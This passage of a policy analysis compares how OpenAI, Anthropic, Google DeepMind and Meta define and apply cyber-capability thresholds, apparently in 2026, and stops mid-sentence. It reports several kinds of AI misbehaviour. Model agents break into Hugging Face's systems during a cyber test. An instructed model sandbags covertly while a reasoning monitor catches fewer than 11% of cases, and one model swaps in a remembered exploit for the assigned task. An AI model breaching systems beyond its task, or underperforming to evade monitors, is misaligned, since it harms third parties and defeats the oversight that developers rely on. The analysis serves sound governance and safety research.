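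OpenAI was apparently still using the 2025 version in mid-November 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach when it published a companion document for new laws in California and the EU. That companion, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has cyber risk tiers of its own. In August the company announced that it would revise the 2025 text, but OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has a section on evidence for the Critical cyber level. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

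### The High level

OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The definition gives two ways of doing this, and either is enough:

- **Whole operations:** "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets"
- **Flaws:** "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities"

Short tasks can test most of the clause on flaws, but they can't settle what "operationally relevant" means. A flaw is useful to an attacker if many people run the software and exploiting it gives access to something worth having. A flaw planted in a practice program has neither property. A capture-the-flag score can therefore show that a model has the skill, but someone still has to judge whether the skill carries over to real software.

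Testing whole operations requires a cyber range, but OpenAI's phrase "reasonably hardened" is open to interpretation. Readers could disagree about whether it covers a network without security staff, like the one in the range The Last Ones. A model that finishes that range might therefore be High on one reading and not on the other.

It is also unclear how much human help "automating" allows, for example whether a model has automated the discovery of flaws if a person picks the program and checks the answers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, called the High level "pretty vague" and objected that AI might hugely boost human attackers before it automates anything. Because the definition introduces its two clauses about automation with "including", OpenAI could still rate such a model High for removing a bottleneck in some other way, but it would have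 to base that judgement on the word "bottlenecks" alone.

### The Critical level

There are also two ways to reach Critical. The first is for a model with tools to find unknown flaws and turn them into "functional zero-day exploits", covering "all severity levels". It must do this "without human intervention", and its targets must be "many" hardened "critical systems" that are in real use. The second is for the model to invent a "novel" way of attacking hardened targets and carry out the whole attack itself, after a person has supplied only a broad goal.

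The amount of human help is clearer at Critical than at High, although someone still has to choose the target, supply the software and check the result. Most of the other terms are vaguer. "Many" could mean five systems or fifty. People could disagree about whether a web browser is a "critical system" in the way that a power station's controls are. Judging whether an attack is "novel" requires comparing it with what attackers already do, much of which is secret.

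| Clause | Could short tasks test it? | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| High: finding and exploiting flaws | Mostly | Whether the flaws matter to a real attacker |
| High: whole operations | No, it needs a cyber range | How much defence is "reasonable" |
| Critical: zero-days | Partly | How many systems are "many", and which are critical |
| Critical: novel attacks | No, it needs a whole operation | What counts as novel |

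The zero-day clause describes work that falls between a short task and a long operation, because it is bounded but may take a very long time. A test of short tasks would measure some of the necessary skills but not persistence.

Of the seven items a complete threshold has to settle, OpenAI's levels cover the task and the consequence, and give some indication of the target and the permitted human help. They leave out the length of the task, the token budget and the success rate, so it is unclear whether a model that found one serious zero-day in a hundred expensive attempts would count as Critical.

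### From capture-the-flag scores to the first High model

OpenAI's early warning about its models' cyber capabilities came from short tasks. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In December, OpenAI said it was now planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach" the High level. It pointed in particular to models' growing ability to work on their own for long periods.

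This was a sensible use of a short-task score. A rise from 27% to 76% in three months suggests that a company with months of safeguard work ahead should start that work, though the rise doesn't show that a model can automate attacks on real targets. The framework already required OpenAI to start on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a level. The December policy went further by making High the working assumption for every new model.

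OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* dates the announcement to 5 February and reports that OpenAI was also piloting a trusted-access scheme, which gives vetted security workers fuller use of a model. When OpenAI looked back on the decision in September, it still described the model as "treated as High", which is a weaker claim than saying it was shown to be High.

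In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI retired the two short, self-contained tests it had used to help decide when a model was High. They were its internal capture-the-flag set and a benchmark called CVE-Bench. Both had saturated by September 2026, about seven months after the first High model, and were no longer useful.

OpenAI trains High models to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers (separate programs that look for misuse) while the models work, and looks for abuse afterwards. It has strengthened these safeguards with each launch since February. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, was also rated High.

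### Astra

In the summer of 2026, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cyber test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already tightening its controls when the first worrying Astra results arrived.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It cited internal tests from the previous few days and the opinions of experts, but gave no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and planned tests by government agencies and selected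 AI safety organisations.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads were still on hold, along with the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

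**28 August.** OpenAI restarted the large training run under new safety and security requirements.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not yet give a release date.

**3 September.** OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with a system card that gave its final rating as Critical for cybersecurity.

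OpenAI attributed its wider slowdown only partly to the doubt about Astra. The other cause was the Hugging Face break-in, which had already stopped training for two weeks. The doubt about Astra also meant that work on the model had to meet the strictest security controls, and OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and tests to all use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

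OpenAI also handled the Critical level differently from what the 2025 text suggested. The company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it didn't. It also didn't halt all development of Astra, and work that met the new controls continued. OpenAI could fairly answer that the halt applies only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that the August controls did this. But it had published no Critical standard beforehand, so outsiders had nothing to compare the controls with.

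### Release terms

Because Astra was rated Critical, OpenAI at first allowed only a small group of testers to use it for advanced cyber work. Verified defenders were to get this access next, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI still opened ordinary access widely.

The GPT-6 Astra card reports that Astra completes 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration that a flaw is exploitable by default, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's own defences, the figure rises from 7.4% to 76.9%. Defenders in the programme can also have Astra find, analyse and patch flaws, and it completed all the test requests of this kind. This approach to dual use leaves the skill in the model, and OpenAI decides who may use it by checking their identity.

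OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies then tried to break the full set of safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI found some in its own searches and says it has addressed them.

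### Does the evidence fit the wording?

The best evidence for the rating comes from two long tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a hardened target, and common research tools, and let it use up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

In the first test, Astra broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. Both exploits relied on previously unknown flaws.

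These results fit "functional zero-day exploits" very well. They fit "without human intervention" fairly well, although a person noticed the missing protections and set the second browser task. "Many" is harder to support with two targets. Irregular also reports zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular must therefore mean different things by "hardened", or have tested rather different systems.

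OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold is also looser than the threshold. *Path to Astra* describes a model that can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". A person who corrects the model once a day is intervening but not guiding each step. The summary also leaves out "critical systems" and "all severity levels". OpenAI quotes the formal wording in the same post, but the evidence fits the summary better.

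I would not count this against the decision, since a loose reading of "many" put Astra under stricter rules sooner. But the same looseness would let a company keep a similar model at High by requiring a third target, or a tenth.

OpenAI's automated tests give a rough idea of where it draws the line in practice. On 22 September it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, to the card and kept both at High:

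| Test | GPT-6 Luna (High) | GPT-6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: exploiting known browser flaws | 43.4% | 81.7% | 100% |
| The same kind of test with flaws from June to August 2026 | 0% | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro: finding flaws in browser code | 34.2% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking out of restricted environments | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

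ExploitBench makes Sol look close to Astra, but the tests with newer flaws do not. OpenAI suspects that the ExploitBench scores are too high because the models remember old flaws. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one, and used that instead. (The 39% in the blog post by noze appears to come from the same test as the 31.5% here, perhaps under different settings.)

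The Sandbox Bench row is the most interesting for anyone drafting a short-task threshold. The benchmark's 22 challenges use the capture-the-flag format. OpenAI had just retired its older challenges in this format as too easy, but all except one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench are real zero-days, and the test clearly separates Astra from the other models. So a self-contained, automatically graded exercise can still be useful for testing the most capable models if the flaws are new and difficult. Such a test will not stay useful for long, however, because the software's maintainers should be fixing the flaws.

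The Critical rating is no longer limited to the most expensive model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity in November. The two models launched on the same day. In 2025, one commentator had called the Critical level "extremely high".

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

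On 7 August OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that a model had reached a capability level. The framework has no explicit rule for acting on that basis, though it comes close. It calls for OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a level, and to treat a model with extreme caution if forecasts put it at Critical. Both conditions require more evidence than "cannot rule out".

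The main argument for the rule is that a dangerous model can do harm in the time it takes to get proof. OpenAI took 25 days to go from the first announcement to a firm rating. Its staff were training and testing Astra during that time, and the Hugging Face break-in had just shown that a model can cause damage before release. Waiting for proof would have left Astra under weaker controls for most of August.

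A simple calculation shows why acting early can make sense. Let p be the probability that a model is Critical, C the cost of extra controls, and L the damage to expect from a Critical model without them. If the controls work, they are worth having when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

Suppose the controls cost $200 million, and a Critical model without them has a 5% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. Then L is $10 billion, and the controls are worthwhile once p exceeds 2%. These numbers are invented, but with harms as large as those in OpenAI's framework, the break-even probability will often be low.

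Tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because a better harness or a longer run might reveal more. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. There is no evidence that Astra did so in its cyber tests, but a low score from a model that could sandbag undetected is less reassuring than low scores used to be.

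This last argument is also a problem for the rule. If every test gives only a lower bound, no test can rule out Critical, and the rule taken literally would apply to every capable model. OpenAI doesn't take it literally, because it kept GPT-6 Sol at High, largely on the grounds that it performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already placed below Critical. OpenAI must therefore accept some level of doubt, like the 2% in the calculation, but it hasn't published that level. The comparison with an earlier model is also open to Jackson and colleagues' objection about small increases adding up.

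Outsiders therefore cannot check whether OpenAI invoked the rule at the right time. The August announcement contained no scores. The September system card contained many, but it doesn't state what score on any cyber test would have made the doubt reasonable. OpenAI does publish such marks for biology. On one virology test, for example, the mark for High is 31%, and Astra scored about 56%.

Outside testing by Irregular and AISI has filled only part of this gap, and neither organisation decided the rating. The external cyber results in the Astra card come from Irregular. AISI's published contribution was about how easily monitors could follow the model's reasoning, and AISI had limited time for that work.

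The track record is too short to show much about whether the rule acts on small doubts. In August the rule led to one public alarm about Critical cyber ability, which turned out to be correct. That is reassuring about Astra, but a rule that acts on small doubts should sometimes produce false alarms. If every future alarm also ends in a Critical rating, OpenAI may be waiting until it is nearly sure before raising one.

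OpenAI has written a more precise version of the same idea for its monitoring system. When the system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. This rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but it specifies the trigger, the deadline and the consequence, so an auditor with access to the logs could check whether staff followed it. The Critical level doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, so an auditor would first have to ask OpenAI.

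## Anthropic's restricted release without a fixed cyber threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. OpenAI could compare Astra with a written cyber level, but Anthropic had removed the entry on cyber from its main safety policy in February.

Anthropic has two frontier safety frameworks. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023, is voluntary. The Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, is meant to satisfy SB 53 and other laws. Only the compliance framework now covers cyber offence.

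### How the cyber entry disappeared

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a general commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

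For cyber, however, version 2.2 had only a placeholder, which Anterola and colleagues quote in full. It described an ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", such as by finding new chains of zero-day exploits, writing complex malware or running large, stealthy intrusions. Anthropic added that "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present", so the entry attached no consequence to a model having this ability.

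The Frontier Model Forum lists this placeholder as Anthropic's threshold. The Forum published its table on 13 February 2026, eleven days before version 3.0 took effect, and copied the description without the sentence about the threshold being unclear. A reader could easily think that Anthropic had a working cyber threshold like OpenAI's. Jackson and colleagues had printed the same description in January, but with "N/A" in the risk-level column, which reflects its status better.

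Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.0 dropped the category without settling the question, and later versions did not restore it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. The research threshold extends to fields such as weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests it only for AI research.

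The removal was easy to miss. Anthropic usually publishes a redline, a copy of the policy with every change marked. Its version list has redlines for version 2.2 and versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 3.0, though a redline of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable. The policy's changelog doesn't mention cyber. Its entry for version 3.0 describes "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a post about the reasons.

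Such gaps are common across the industry. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks with the developers' own accounts of the changes. For 64% of the material changes, a reader of the account would not have learned both what had changed and in which direction. The figure was 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones. A Claude model did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human coder, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

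Dropping the entry removed few of Anthropic's obligations, because the company had never attached safeguards to it. But it also removed a public admission that cyber capabilities might need a threshold and didn't have one.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. The new RSP therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will not commit to the industry-wide part unilaterally.

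This explains why the promises became weaker, but not why Anthropic removed cyber but kept biological weapons. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it wants the policy to concentrate on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most", and it uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It deals with the broader legal definitions in separate documents. Anthropic may have removed cyber because it considered cyber attacks a lower priority.

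If so, the ranking is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advice to lawmakers. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company's June 2026 policy proposal names four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research and the large-scale discovery of software flaws. The first three correspond roughly to the thresholds in the RSP, but the fourth was still missing from the RSP a month later.

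In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In version 3.4, it writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's experience with its AI research threshold supports this argument. The company defined that threshold fairly precisely: a model would meet it by being able to replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had to reword the definition in April and again in July, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It dropped the cyber threshold but kept trying to define this one.

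Anthropic's first RSP included a test of autonomy based on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 the company turned its autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts further testing and faster preparation of stricter safeguards but doesn't impose them automatically. It made the change because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't justify those safeguards. A short-horizon cyber threshold could have the same problem, because a model may pass a test of tasks a few hours long well before it is dangerous enough to restrict.

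### Risk tiers in the compliance framework

Anterola and colleagues are right that the RSP has no cyber threshold, but Anthropic does sort models into capability tiers for several risks, including cyber offence, in its compliance framework. The framework, which Anthropic published shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, also describes how the company mitigates those risks.

Jackson and colleagues looked at the original tiers in January and singled out three criteria: the novelty of an attack, its persistence, and how far the model automates it. In security, persistence usually means keeping a foothold in a system after breaking in. The criteria add degrees to the single description in version 2.2, and the automation criterion concerns how much human help a model still needs. Persistence and automation are mostly features of long operations, so a model that excelled only at short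 tasks might land in a low tier.

Jackson and colleagues also note that Anthropic didn't explicitly link the tiers to thresholds. Without stated consequences, the tiers grade models but don't specify what the company must do when a model reaches one.

According to Zhu, Anthropic later revised the tiers on 2 March 2026 and issued version 2 of the framework on 24 July. The framework's changelog describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal that hosted them, so outsiders can't check the company's description of the changes against the old wording.

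The RSP did not oblige Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The compliance framework may have done so, but the tiers that applied in April are in one of the texts withdrawn from the portal, so readers can no longer check there. When Anthropic announced the framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", but a duty to publish the current text does not ensure this if earlier texts are no longer available.

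### Holding back Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They may use the model to scan open-source code as well as their own.

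The RSP allowed Anthropic to restrict the release without a fixed cyber threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, made clear that the company may pause development or take other measures even when the policy doesn't require them. Anthropic said that readers of version 3.0 had prompted this clarification and that it had always had this freedom.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's simulated network attack, another sign of a jump in capability.

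A count of flaws is hard to interpret without a baseline. The count depends on how much code the model searched, how many tokens it used and how good its harness was, as Riegler and colleagues showed with a tiny model. The fairest comparison would give an older model the same code, token budget and harness, and count the flaws it missed.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on how well Mythos Preview exploits flaws and how well it finds them. It found that in April the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but considered the practical gain in finding them unclear. The best-known evidence for restricting the model, the thousands of flaws it discovered, therefore concerns the skill for which the improvement is less certain.

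Seven months is a large lead in this field. AISI's cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, which would nearly triple them in seven months. Epoch was measuring something else, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the jump. The lead was also temporary, and a restriction of this kind mostly gives defenders time to patch.

Epoch's distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them matters when designing a short-task threshold. A threshold based only on finding flaws might have missed Mythos Preview's most unusual feature, its jump in exploitation ability. A separate test of exploitation would have been more likely to detect that jump, and would probably have flagged fewer purely defensive tools.

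### General release with safeguards

On 9 June, about two months after the April restriction, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had moved from limiting who could use a model of this class to limiting which requests it would answer.

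The US government's export-control order interrupted the release later that month. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, it also explained its cyber safeguards in more detail. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company divides cyber requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. The safeguards block, monitor or allow a request depending on its group. Anthropic was also temporarily blocking some routine security testing.

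Anthropic classes ransomware development, for example, as prohibited use and vulnerability discovery as high-risk dual use. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for fuller access on some models, much as defenders can with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue. The two companies adopted similar controls, although only OpenAI had a written cyber threshold in its main safety policy.

The four groups are based on the likely use of a request, apparently not on the task's length or difficulty. The June jailbreak, a request to fix the flaws in a codebase, shows how hard it can be to tell the groups apart.

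There was also no agreed way to judge how serious that jailbreak was. Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it hopes will help developers and governments discuss them in consistent terms. If both sides had accepted such a scale beforehand, they might still have disagreed about the rating, but they would have been arguing about the same question.

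### What a written threshold would have changed

Judgement allowed Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview without first having to show that the model met a definition. A definition written in February would have relied on the tests of the time, many of which were soon close to saturation. OpenAI likewise acted in August before it could establish that Astra was Critical.

The weakness of relying on judgement is that Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking any cyber rule in the RSP. This is still true under version 3.4. The table shows what the policy would require if a new model improved sharply in cyber ability alone.

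| Provision in version 3.4 | What triggers it | Would a leap in cyber alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards | Chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | No |
| Risk report every three to six months | The calendar | A report is due anyway, but it need not cover cyber |
| Compulsory outside review | A model that meets the automated-research threshold, if the public report has major redactions | No, although Anthropic's oversight trust can request a review |
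| Delay when Anthropic is ahead, or when competitors are safer | A model that meets the automated-research threshold | No |

Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover. Its conduct in April makes this more credible, but one decision is weak evidence of what the company would do if pausing meant giving up more or if a competitor were closer to catching up.

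Outsiders also have no standard for judging the decision. Epoch could question how large the jump was, but it couldn't show that Anthropic had acted too early or too late, because the RSP doesn't specify how large a jump would justify a restriction. Anthropic may well have been right that its safeguards were good enough by June to release Fable 5, but the RSP also contains no checkable condition for ending a restriction.

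Adding a consequence to the 2025 description would not have solved this. Mythos Preview fits the description well, but earlier models arguably do too. Jackson and colleagues recount two cases that Anthropic investigated. In early 2025, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Espionage may not count as "destructive", but AI had clearly enhanced both operations. A threshold with that wording might have been triggered a year before Mythos Preview, and the same consequence would then have applied to very different models.

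Anthropic was therefore right that the threshold was unclear in 2025. But its autonomy checkpoint shows that a company can make a commitment before it knows which safeguards a model will need. A checkpoint for cyber would have required Anthropic to investigate Mythos Preview further and prepare safeguards, but Anthropic could still have decided the terms of release.

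## Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft: thresholds based on uplift and outcomes

The cyber thresholds in Google DeepMind's, Meta's, Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks mostly describe what would change if people had the model: more harm, a particular disaster, or a more dangerous attacker. OpenAI's levels instead describe what a model can do. To show that a model has crossed a threshold of the first kind, a developer has to compare what happens with the model to what would happen without it. A short task measures only the model, so it can supply only part of the evidence.

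### Added harm at severe scale

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, calls its main thresholds critical capability levels and has one for cyber. A model reaches that level if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale". The definition does not specify an attacker, target or skill.

One way to write the added harm over a year is

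added harm = (N₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × h₀)

where N is the number of successful high-impact attacks, h is the average harm from each, and the subscripts mean with the model (1) and without it (0). Suppose that without the model there would be two such attacks a year, costing $500 million each, and with it there would be three, costing $600 million each. The added harm is then $800 million a year. The numbers are invented, but they show the difficulty: the model's test scores appear nowhere in the formula. Somebody has to estimate how a gain in skill changes the number and size of attacks.

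In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. Cyber attacks have a much longer record, but few have caused severe harm, so estimates of severe harm from them are probably uncertain too, though less so.

The strongest part of Google's definition is its baseline. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, which answers Jackson and colleagues' objection that small increases can add up unnoticed. If each of four successive models halves the cost of an attack, the fourth cuts it to a sixteenth of what it would be without AI, but a comparison with the third model would show only a halving.

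When deciding whether to release a model, Google may accept the remaining risk partly because other companies have already released similarly capable models with few safeguards. A competitor's careless release can therefore reduce what Google has to do without changing the threshold.

Before Google releases a model that has reached the critical level, its governance body must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. For cyber, this requirement applies only to external releases, so it would not cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. Google must still protect the model from theft during development.

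### Finding the expensive step

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests for uplift. The researchers started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. They derived seven archetypal attack chains from these attempts. An attack chain is the sequence of stages from first reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal.

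For each stage, the researchers asked how much time, labour and expertise a human attacker needs, and how hard the stage is to repeat at scale. A stage that is very demanding by these measures is a bottleneck. They compare the method to measuring inflation, in which economists track the price of a fixed basket of goods. Google would track the resources needed for a representative set of attacks as models improve.

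To see why bottlenecks matter, suppose an attack takes 70 days: 3 to prepare, 60 to find a usable flaw and 7 to carry out. A model that made preparation and execution instantaneous would save only 10 days (14%), while one that made finding the flaw ten times faster would save 54 days (77%). The second model would help the attacker far more, even though the first might well score higher on a broad set of short tasks because it excels at two of the three stages.

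Rodriguez and colleagues then wrote 50 new challenges across the attack chain, so that no model could have seen the solutions. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them at least once:

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 6 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 0 |

It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16%, and Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not significantly assist high-impact attacks. Those scores are far out of date, but one of the study's criticisms has held up well, namely that evaluators concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected skills such as evading detection. About a year and a half later, evasion was the one kind of short task in Irregular's tests that GPT-6 Astra had not mastered.

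Separate exercises can therefore provide useful evidence for Google's threshold if they test a bottleneck. They can show that a resource-intensive stage of an attack now takes fewer resources, but not how many more people would attack as a result. The "harm" in the threshold depends on that number.

The catalogue records what attackers tried with the AI they had at the time, so it will contain few examples of attacks that only a better model would make possible. To compensate, Google includes attacks that it expects in future and keeps updating the set.

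### Alert levels

Google sets an alert threshold below the critical level, to give warning that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two levels is a safety buffer.

The right size for the buffer depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. If L is the critical level as a time horizon, T is the time until the next assessment and d is the doubling time, the alert should be no higher than

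alert = L × 2^(−T/d)

Google doesn't state its levels in hours, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose the critical level were eight hours and the doubling time were 4.7 months, as AISI estimates for cyber tasks. The alert would have to be set at about 5.1 hours if assessments were three months apart, and at about 3.3 hours if they were six months apart. If the doubling time were three months, even assessments three months apart would require an alert at four hours.

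In the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning and every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort. Version 3.1 ties full assessments to new models and substantial updates, and allows Google to test more often or change the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

A buffer works only if progress is fairly steady. Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, argued in testimony for a June 2026 hearing that the latest models' cyber skills were in line with long-term trends. But Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws. A jump of that size would exceed a three-month buffer.

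ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' policies, quotes Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer the company's newest model. According to the card, Gemini 3.1 Pro had better cyber skills than Gemini 3 Pro. Both models had reached the alert threshold, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below the critical level. Google was already applying cyber safeguards.

This shows that the model was between two levels, but not how close it was to the upper one. The alert also stops distinguishing between models once they all pass it. If Google judges that a model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, it may raise the alert level. That makes sense when a test saturates, but it also means the company can reset its own alert. To judge the change, outsiders would need to see the old level, the new level and the reasons for raising it.

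A short-task threshold could serve as an alert of this kind. It could also become one of Google's tracked capability levels, which version 3.1 introduced for significant risks that may appear below the critical levels. These levels cover weapons and misaligned AI, but not cyber. The misaligned AI level applies when Google "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control. This is the same kind of rule that OpenAI improvised for Astra, but written down and for a different risk.

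### Named outcomes

Meta works backwards from three cyber outcomes, each involving large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. These could result from a cyber attack that AI makes easier or cheaper, automated exploitation of zero-days in popular software, or fraud on a huge scale. Meta rates a model High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario that leads to one of these outcomes.

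The Frontier Model Forum's table quotes an older version, in which the first outcome was the automated compromise of a corporate network with best-practice protection, such as full patching and multi-factor login. In the April 2026 version, the target needs to have only the security typical of its kind of environment. Typical networks are easier to break into, so a weaker model could now qualify, although the attack must also cause great harm.

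Meta made another part of the test easier to meet. In version 1.1, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which a company could deny whenever a competitor had a similar model. Meta also promised in that version to stop development if it couldn't mitigate a critical risk. The new version drops that wording but still allows development to continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the revised framework as more rigorous, and the cyber wording mostly supports this.

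Of the four companies, Meta also gives the clearest account of how it uses results on short tasks to make a decision. It starts with simple capture-the-flag tasks, each with a single target and minimal defences. If a model scores below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the risk is moderate or lower. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and holds back deployment until harder tests are done.

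The 75% is a "pass@10" score, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model has the same chance p on every attempt, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A model needs a p of only about 13% to reach 75%, so the screen is much more sensitive than "75%" suggests, and most leading models should now reach that threshold. This is acceptable because the screen is meant to clear weak models. The provisional High rating also specifies how much evidence is enough to restrict a model while doubt remains, which OpenAI left open.

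The harder tests decide the final rating. Meta gives two examples of results that would make a model High:

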